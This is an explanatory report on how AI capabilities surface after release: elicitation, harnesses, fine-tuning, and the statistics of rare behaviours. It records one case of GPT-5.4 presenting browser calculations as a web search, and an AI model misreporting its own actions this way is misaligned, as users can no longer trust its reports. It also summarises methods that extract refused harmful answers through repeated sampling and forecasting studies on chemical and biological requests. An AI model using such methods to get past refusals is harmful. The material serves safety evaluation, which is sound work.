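# Detecting AI capabilities that appear after release, and who is able to detect them

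## What counts as a capability found after release

A capability found after release is something an AI model can do that nobody had identified when its developer first let outsiders use it. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text that can answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Developers test these models before release, but the tests miss some capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a set of policy proposals by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, calls this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". In one harmless example from the paper, users discovered that a language model solves more problems when the request tells it to reason step by step, with no change to the model itself.

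### The basic terms

A *capability* is what a model can do when somebody uses it well, whether or not anyone has yet made it do so. A model that can add four-digit numbers after seeing one worked example has that capability even if its users have only asked for recipes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts how competently a system performs a task, so capability comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how AI systems might escape human direction, uses the term for what a system can do under ideal conditions. Nobody knows beforehand what the ideal conditions for a given task are, so measurements give only a lower bound on capability.

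A *propensity* is what a model tends to do unasked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, which keeps it from producing the best allocation it could. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task rises steadily as ability exceeds difficulty, so more capability never hurts. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. One test item in the paper offers ten dollars for certain, thirty dollars at even odds, or five hundred dollars at one chance in a hundred. The thirty-dollar bet is worth the most on average (fifteen dollars, against ten and five), so too much risk-taking leads a system to choose the five hundred and too much caution leads it to choose the ten. The paper therefore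 multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that the modelled chance of success is highest in an ideal band between the extremes. When the researchers pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other, capabilities and propensities together predicted the models' success better than either did alone.

The distinction between ability and tendency matters because a model that does something unasked is clearly able to do it, but a model that never does it may lack the ability or merely the tendency. Its ordinary behaviour would look the same in either case.

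*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do. For example, a tester might rewrite a failed question, add two solved examples and allow ten attempts. A *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, such as a coding assistant that lets the model run a program it has written, read the error message and try again.

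*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, as OpenAI did when it opened ChatGPT to the public. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model for real work inside that company, before or without release, such as having an unreleased model write part of the company's code. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A model can become open-weight against its developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMa model to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the files on several websites in breach of the terms.

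A model's parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the process that repeatedly adjusts them. This adjustment normally stops when training ends. Some systems continue to learn from new data, but most released models have fixed weights, which conversations with users don't change. A model that people use in October therefore has the same weights as it did in March, unless the developer has replaced it. If someone gets it to do something new in October, then probably either the ability was already present but nobody had found it, or something outside the weights supplied it. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose overall capabilities depend on the tools she has.

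### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI often call surprising abilities "emergent", but they use the word in two senses. In the technical sense, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. When the paper plots scores against model size, the curves stay near the level of random guessing and then rise sharply. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the larger models' scores.

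Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump can come from the scoring rule. Suppose the chance *p* that a model gets any one digit right improves smoothly as models grow, and the answer has five digits. If the model scores only when all five are right, its chance of scoring is roughly *p* to the fifth power. This treats the digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is an approximation. The model scores 3% when *p* is 0.5, 33% at 0.8 and 77% at 0.95, which looks like a sudden jump on a chart. If the measure is instead the number of wrong digits, the expected number falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, with no jump.

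Schaeffer and colleagues then checked the idea on real outputs. GPT-3 models of different sizes appeared to leap on multiplication and addition when graded right or wrong, but improved gradually when they graded the same answers by how many symbols were wrong. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues drew many of their cases, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

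That explains many of the apparent jumps, though probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already granted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions vanished once the score took account of the probability the model gave to each option. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large multiple-choice exams took off past a certain point in training even under continuous scores. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed five sizes of the openly available Pythia models, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting point. Some abilities appeared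 abruptly when the model learned which parts of the text to attend to, and the timing varied by chance from run to run. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the finding is suggestive at best for the models that companies now sell. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the literature, also raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it leaps under one measure but climbs steadily under a finer one.

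The other, looser use of "emergent" refers to an ability that people discover late in a finished model. Detecting abilities after release is a problem of late discovery, and the argument over scaling curves does not settle it either way. An ability that appears abruptly at 13 billion parameters might be found in the first afternoon of testing, while one that grows smoothly from each model to the next might go unnoticed for a year because no one thought to test for it. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right in every case, a smooth curve helps only people who are already measuring the right task.

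The two phenomena sometimes overlap. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A tester who tried the technique on a small model and saw no benefit might reasonably have dropped it, and so missed its effect on a large one. And if chance in training partly decides which abilities a model acquires, as the Pythia experiments suggest, then failing to find an ability in one model is weak evidence that another model of the same size and training recipe lacks it.

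### Four ways an ability surfaces late

In the simplest case, the model already had the capability at release, but the tests did not reveal it. *Unexpected capabilities*, an article from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains that this is hard to rule out because a hundred tests in which a model never lies show only that it did not lie in those situations, while a single lie would prove that it can. The article compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Wei and colleagues similarly acknowledge that nobody explicitly trains a model for most of the tasks it can do, and that no list of those tasks exists.

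Long after the release of GPT-3, outsiders noticed that the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" made OpenAI's models misbehave. When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT defined the word "distribute". This popular example shows that odd behaviour can go unnoticed in a model for years, but it is a weaker example of a capability found after release, because it is a malfunction and nobody gained a new use for the model from it.

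An enhancement can also add the ability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sort such improvements into five types: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (harnesses), techniques for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. They estimate that many of these improvements raise performance as much as several times more training compute would. Prompting methods don't fit neatly into either this case or the previous one. A prompt adds only words, so if the right words are enough, the ability was already in the model. A web browser or a calculator adds something the model did not have, and if the ability disappears along with the tool, it belonged to the combined system. For example, a language model can synthesise chemicals when connected to laboratory robots, but in a chat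 window it can only describe how. Even careful tests of the bare model therefore cannot cover every system that someone later builds on it.

An update to the model can also add an ability. The developer may train the model further and release the new weights under the same product name. Customers may also train it further through *fine-tuning*, which uses a much smaller and usually more specialised set of data. Anderljung and colleagues mention a language model that researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples of propaganda so that it could detect more of it. Strictly speaking, the result is a different model, and test results for the old one no longer describe it. An outsider who doesn't know the version history can't tell whether new behaviour comes from an update or from an ability that had long gone unnoticed.

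Anyone can update an open-weight model, and the developer may never hear of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that an assessor should judge such a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. That seems broadly right, though it means that an ability that surfaces in someone's modified copy may be one that a good assessment would have counted from the start.

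The last possibility is that the ability shows too rarely for tests to catch it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI systems typically give varying outputs to identical inputs. A model that succeeds at a hard task once in a thousand attempts will most likely fail every one of a few dozen trials, then succeed for somebody every day once the public has it. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only at about that scale of use. A one-in-a-thousand success counts as a capability if someone can pick out the good attempt. Davidson and colleagues review one enhancement that does this, in which a second program rates a hundred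 candidate answers and submits the best. Such a method can turn an occasional success into a dependable one. Real cases often mix the four possibilities, as when a rare ability becomes visible only after somebody builds the harness that exploits it.

### Drift and incidents

Two other things that people monitor in deployed AI systems are easy to confuse with a newly found capability. The first is *drift*, a change over time in how a system performs. It is typically a decline, and it often happens because the requests the system receives no longer resemble those its builders tested. For example, a customer-service system has drifted if it handled last year's products well but handles this year's poorly. Operators detect drift by comparing present performance on a known task with a known baseline, but no baseline exists for an ability that nobody knew about. The second is whether a system continues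 to work as intended. Rao and colleagues call checks for this functionality monitoring, and an operator could carry them out flawlessly for years without learning that the model can also do something else.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and each law defines which incidents are reportable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitoring draws on: data on impacts and incidents, data on how companies integrate and use a model, and data on use within particular applications. A capability can be discovered without an incident, as when users found step-by-step prompting and no one came to harm. An incident can also occur without revealing a new capability. If a chatbot invents a court ruling and a lawyer cites it to a judge, that is an incident, but false claims of this sort are already a known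 weakness.

Sometimes a harmful event is the first sign that a model has a capability. An incident report that describes only the damage will not show whether the capability came from the model, the harness or a recent update. Finding that out requires a record of the prompt, the tools in use and the model version.

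## How a released model comes to do more

A released model's weights do not change between updates, so any capability it gains in that time comes from the text, software and computing power that people use with it. The developer or a customer can also train it further. Davidson and colleagues call any improvement made after the main training a *post-training enhancement*. Some enhancements need a laboratory's resources, but many need only an account and some time.

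### Prompting methods

Any user can try a new prompt. The best-known example, the instruction to think step by step, dates from 2022. Researchers already knew that large models did better at arithmetic when the prompt included a few problems with the working written out. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that this one-sentence instruction could give much of the same improvement without any examples.

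"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to customers. The researchers gave it a question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back in, added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the output. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step school word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. Google's largest PaLM model made similar gains, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Showing text-davinci-002 eight solved problems without the reasoning steps raised its MultiArith accuracy to only 33.8%.

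The step-by-step sentence did not help on every test. Scores on two sets of easier arithmetic problems hardly changed, and on a test of common sense they fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One result shows how easily a tester can mistake a formatting problem for a missing ability. Asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, the model scored 12.8% without the sentence. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so many of its answers were probably unusable. With a different closing phrase, and still without the sentence, the model scored 53.8%. The arithmetic gain held with that phrase too, as the sentence raised the MultiArith score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

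Researchers found better prompts within months. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that collected reasoning that had led to correct answers, then searched for the opening words that made such reasoning most likely. It chose a longer instruction to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer", which raised the two scores again, to 82.0% and 43.0%.

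None of this required training. Writing out the reasoning makes each answer longer, however, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it can make an answer up to ten times as expensive to produce. Developers have since built this reasoning into their models. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply, so Kojima's sentence would probably add little to them.

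### Tools and the compute-equivalent gain

A tool supplies something that the weights lack, such as exact arithmetic or today's news. Davidson and colleagues compare tools, such as a calculator, with prompts and fine-tuning methods by converting each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement. To calculate it, researchers test a model trained with compute *C*, add the enhancement and test it again, then estimate the compute *C′* at which a model without the enhancement would match the improved score. The gain is *C′/C*.

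One example is Toolformer, a version of the 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each covering 128 passages of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), or about 262 million tokens in total. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.1% of the original training.

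GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 20 times as many as GPT-J. Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to use external tools, nevertheless beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A plain model would therefore have needed more than 20 times GPT-J's training compute to do as well, so the gain on these tests is above 20. On a question-answering test, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times GPT-J's compute, so the gain is above 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translator, so the gain is about 1.

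GPT-J and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, which may explain some of the gap. Davidson and colleagues note that the Toolformer estimate is one of two, out of thirteen, that compare models from different families.

Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, 0.1% of which is $50,000. Some enhancements added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by 100 or more.

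These figures are dated, since they describe models from about GPT-3 to GPT-4, and they were rough even then. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, and researchers have some reason to choose tests that make their new methods look good. One of the models in the step-by-step comparison had also received too little training for its size, which inflated the estimated gain of about 9, and newer models gave smaller figures. The ratio can also become extremely large when extra compute barely helps on a test. One extrapolation for a mathematics benchmark came out at 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these estimates look implausibly high. The ratio is meaningless if no plain model can do the task at all, as with operating laboratory robots.

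Toolformer needed access to the model's weights because it trained the model to call tools. Outsiders can often give a model tools without having its weights. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots, although OpenAI never published its weights.

### Many attempts and a way to choose

Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the good ones, and the simplest way is a vote. When Kojima and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning from PaLM and kept the most common answer, its score rose from 43.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 66.1% to 89.0% on MultiArith.

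Instead of taking a vote, developers can train a judge to rate a hundred candidate answers. In a 2021 study, the judge was a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters and such a judge outperformed one with 175 billion that was fine-tuned only to answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to using more than 26 times as much training compute. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce. On programming problems, a version of DeepMind's AlphaCode with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and only a thousand samples, although the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

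Anyone who can pay for the extra runs and recognise a good answer can use this method. It suits software well because a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas a business plan is much harder to check. The expense matters most to companies that serve millions of requests, but a few hundred attempts may cost very little for someone who needs only one success.

### Fine-tuning and developer updates

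Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Nobody needs permission to fine-tune an open-weight model, so evaluators sometimes fine-tune these models to see what they could become capable of.

The gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey were often large and usually narrow. Google trained its PaLM models further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, cleaned to preserve the mathematical notation. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter one on two hard sets of mathematics and science problems. The extra training used about 10% of the original compute, which was high for the survey. In another study, models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to see which worked, and then trained on the successes, using about 0.04% of the original compute.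 The smallest of them outperformed an untouched model that had used 22 times the compute, though that model is a weak baseline because nobody had fine-tuned it for programming.

A weaker model can also learn from a stronger one. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. This method cannot improve the most capable models, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but a modest open-weight model can improve whenever a better one becomes available.

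Only the developer can change the version that everybody else uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the developer collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and releases it. Developers disclose little about how often they do this.

Updates of this kind can take little compute. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on people's examples of following instructions and then on their preferences between answers, which took about 0.3% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimate that getting the same improvement in following instructions from more initial training would have taken more than 3,900 times the compute, but they estimate no gain on many standard language tests. The 3,900 figure is generous because the training aimed directly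 at the human preferences that the test measured.

### Memory and learning during use

When a chatbot recalls a customer's name from last week, the software has looked up the name and added it to the prompt, and the model's weights have not changed. A *continually learning* model would adjust its weights as people used it. The Oxford initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from every accepted or rejected suggestion. Six months after release, its weights would differ from the ones evaluators tested, and it might have learned hacking techniques from security researchers' legitimate use.

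The initiative says this has not happened at scale with the leading models, and in January 2026 judged it to be some way off. One obstacle is that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, so a model could lose its training to refuse harmful requests.

Memory outside the weights is already common. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found that the agent in OpenAI's Codex maintains its own memory from one session to the next, and that another system, Hermes, improves its own library of written skills. Such memory can add to what an agent is able to do. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, saved the code for each action it had worked out and built harder actions from easier ones. It collected more items than rival agents in the same number of moves.

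A memory like this uses some storage and a longer prompt, and it grows through ordinary use. Two customers on the same model version can therefore end up with systems of different ability, even if the developer changes nothing. Somebody can easily remove a harmful memory entry by deleting the file, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from the weights.

### Harnesses

Memory is one of seven parts that Barbaste and colleagues identify in a harness. The others are the loop that alternates between the model's output and actions, the connection to the model, the tools, the safety controls, the coordination of helper agents, and a way for users to add extensions. The smallest system in their study has about 100 lines of code, one tool, and no helper agents. Its results on a standard software-repair test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size.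 The results are self-reported and come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they do show that one competent programmer can build a useful one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the test, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows too long.

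The two headline figures come from different settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model works through before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set, with the cost of each run, which the table rounds to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
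| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The difference is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, and the better harness was cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize also tried a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

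OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low score on the test had puzzled its own staff. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was testing its own model on a benchmark where the model had done badly. ARC Prize's later runs with Astra make the explanation much more credible.

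Most comparisons between harnesses find smaller effects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates the effects of eight models and four harnesses after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 on its scale, and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, about a fifth as much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another comparison in which five harnesses running the same model differed by up to 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness differed by up to 16.8. It also notes that such studies run each combination only once or twice, so some of the 4.9 points may be due to chance.

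A harness that suits one model may hold another back, and averages can hide this. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested each of three models with several harnesses on six benchmarks and found that changing the harness could reverse the models' ranking. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in both Anthropic's Claude Code harness and Codex. Neither harness was consistently better, and the effect varied by model and scientific field. Fine-tuning can make a model depend even more on its harness. In one study reported in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when used with another.

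The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is probably so large because the Standard harness doesn't provide something the model depends on. Swapping one competent coding harness for another changes much less, because both keep a usable record of the work.

A harness can also do part of the model's work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses that help weaker ones answer questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The questions came from four existing benchmarks. Each builder received a labelled sample of 5% of the data and could revise its harness as often as it liked before the researchers ran it on 3,900 questions. The main target, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.488 without a harness. All 57 runs improved its score, to an average of 0.763. The best harness, built by GPT-5.5, raised it to 0.912, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619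 without a harness. Harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its score by about 0.2.

Much of this improvement came from ordinary code in the strongest harnesses, which recognised a type of question and worked out the answer by rule, rather than from the target model's reasoning. In one run that scored 0.879, code answered every question. The combined system did improve, which is what matters to someone who only wants the answers, but the improvement is much weaker evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini itself can do.

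### Whether the gains fade as models improve

Some people expect harnesses to matter less as models get better, because a strong model can manage its own work. There is decent evidence for this. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a test by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete. METR compared the two general-purpose harnesses it normally uses with the companies' own products, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the general-purpose harness in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

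METR points out that the company products are designed for a person to check in on the work, but its tests run without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. The comparison is also between two good harnesses, so it cannot show how much a poor harness would understate a model's capabilities.

Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger target model. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262 on average, while Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 0.761, gained only 0.110. The harness made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 comparisons, mostly on benchmarks where Gemini was already doing well.

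On the one benchmark where both models started near 0.50, Gemini gained 0.42 and GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.39. Overall, models gained more where they had more room to improve. This suggests that a stronger model benefits less mainly because it has already solved more of the test. But the similar gains are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because that benchmark was also the easiest to answer with code.

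*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Whether stronger models were less sensitive to the harness depended on the pass mark. When a task counted as passed at 0.8 of full credit, stronger models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation). When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, so stronger models were about as sensitive as weaker ones. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast fits the idea that harness effects shrink on work a model already does comfortably and persist on work at the edge of its ability. Astra also fits this idea, since it is one of the strongest models available and has the largest gap between harnesses.

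In 2023 Davidson and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models often gaining more from enhancements than smaller ones. On balance, harness gains do seem to fade for familiar tasks and competent harnesses. That is little reassurance to someone looking for unknown abilities, which by definition are not among the tasks that models already do well on tests.

### What a score describes

A test score describes a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, meaning the effort, tokens and attempts that the tester allowed. Astra scored 17.5% and 62.7% in the same harness, with only the effort changed. Comparisons that omit these details can mislead. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake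 in its own launch coverage.

A finding about a released model can therefore go out of date when the model, the harness or the budget changes. This matters most when testers have looked for an ability and not found it. A model that fails at a dangerous task in a simple harness may still succeed in next year's harness, or for a user who pays for a thousand attempts. A finding that the model can do a task stays valid longer, because anyone with the same weights, harness and budget should be able to repeat the result, allowing for chance. But the model may lose the ability after an update or when a tool it needs is no longer available.

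The change can also come from a company unconnected to the model. Qian and colleagues built harnesses without access to their target model's weights, and stronger builder models produced better harnesses. When one company releases a stronger model, its customers can use it to build better harnesses for other companies' older models. The developers of those older models may have changed nothing and may have no reason to test them again, unless they schedule re-tests around events outside their company.

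## Why testing before release misses rare abilities

Tests before release cover only a small sample of what the public will later do with a model, so they can miss abilities that rarely appear. Testers can use basic probability to calculate how often an ability could appear and still go unseen in a test of a given size.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a fraction *p* of its answers, and a tester collects *n* independent answers. The chance that none of them shows it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If none does, the highest value of *p* still allowed at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For *n* above about 30, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

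If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a million times a day, the behaviour could occur up to 300 times a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the limit on the rate to one in a million, a tester would need three million tests in which the behaviour never appears.

If a model shows a behaviour with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 tests before release have a 1% chance of finding the behaviour. After release, a million uses a day give a 63% chance on the first day and 99.9% within the first week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) works through the same case and arrives at one harmful output a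 day, which is an average; about 37% of days would pass without one.

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Developers usually choose difficult or adversarial requests, which helps them find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often failures happen. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations users had with an older ChatGPT model, removed the model's last answer, and had the new model answer instead. They measured misbehaviour, which is propensity rather than capability, but the same arithmetic applies to anything with a fixed chance per attempt.

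According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Noticing an unfamiliar behaviour is harder than counting a known one. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real answers after the release of GPT-5.4, they assumed they would reliably spot a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. This put their detection limit at 0.00286%, about 1 in 35,000, which is nearly seven times the 3/*n* figure. A new misbehaviour just below that limit could still happen 28 times in every million answers.

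Differences between testing and real use can matter more than sample size. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product.

### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

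Testers can also miss rare behaviour because they ask each question only once or a few times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. Phi-4's rate rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

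Collecting 10,000 answers to every question is impractical, so researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is a hundred times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. The estimates agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. But harmless rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

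Importance sampling needs access to the inside of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and the model's answers. A program sends random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, reaching the target after four rounds implies a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on runaway answer length and repetition, with as few as 200 queries. The resulting probability applies to their artificial prompts, and they warn against reading it as the rate in real use.

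### Forecasting from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes an attempt to predict failures at a scale larger than the test. It starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour. Two queries may both fail to produce the behaviour when asked once, yet one might produce it once in 50 attempts and the other once in 10,000. The probability therefore measures how close the model came to misbehaving, even if it never did so during the test.

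The worst query in a large set is usually worse than the worst in a small one. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, is that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, almost regardless of how the rest are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The worst of *n* queries has roughly the score that only 1/*n* of queries exceed, so the worst score rises linearly with log *n*. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

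Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 100. As powers of ten, these rates have exponents of −4 and −2. A straight line in the score means that the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 1 in 10 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 3 for the worst of 100,000. A test that asked 1,000 queries once each would probably have found no successes.

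The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and in other experiments they extrapolated up to 1,000-fold. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average miss was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical curve missed by about 250-fold on average and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. In a smaller experiment that counted useful instructions in sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average miss was only about 1.5-fold.

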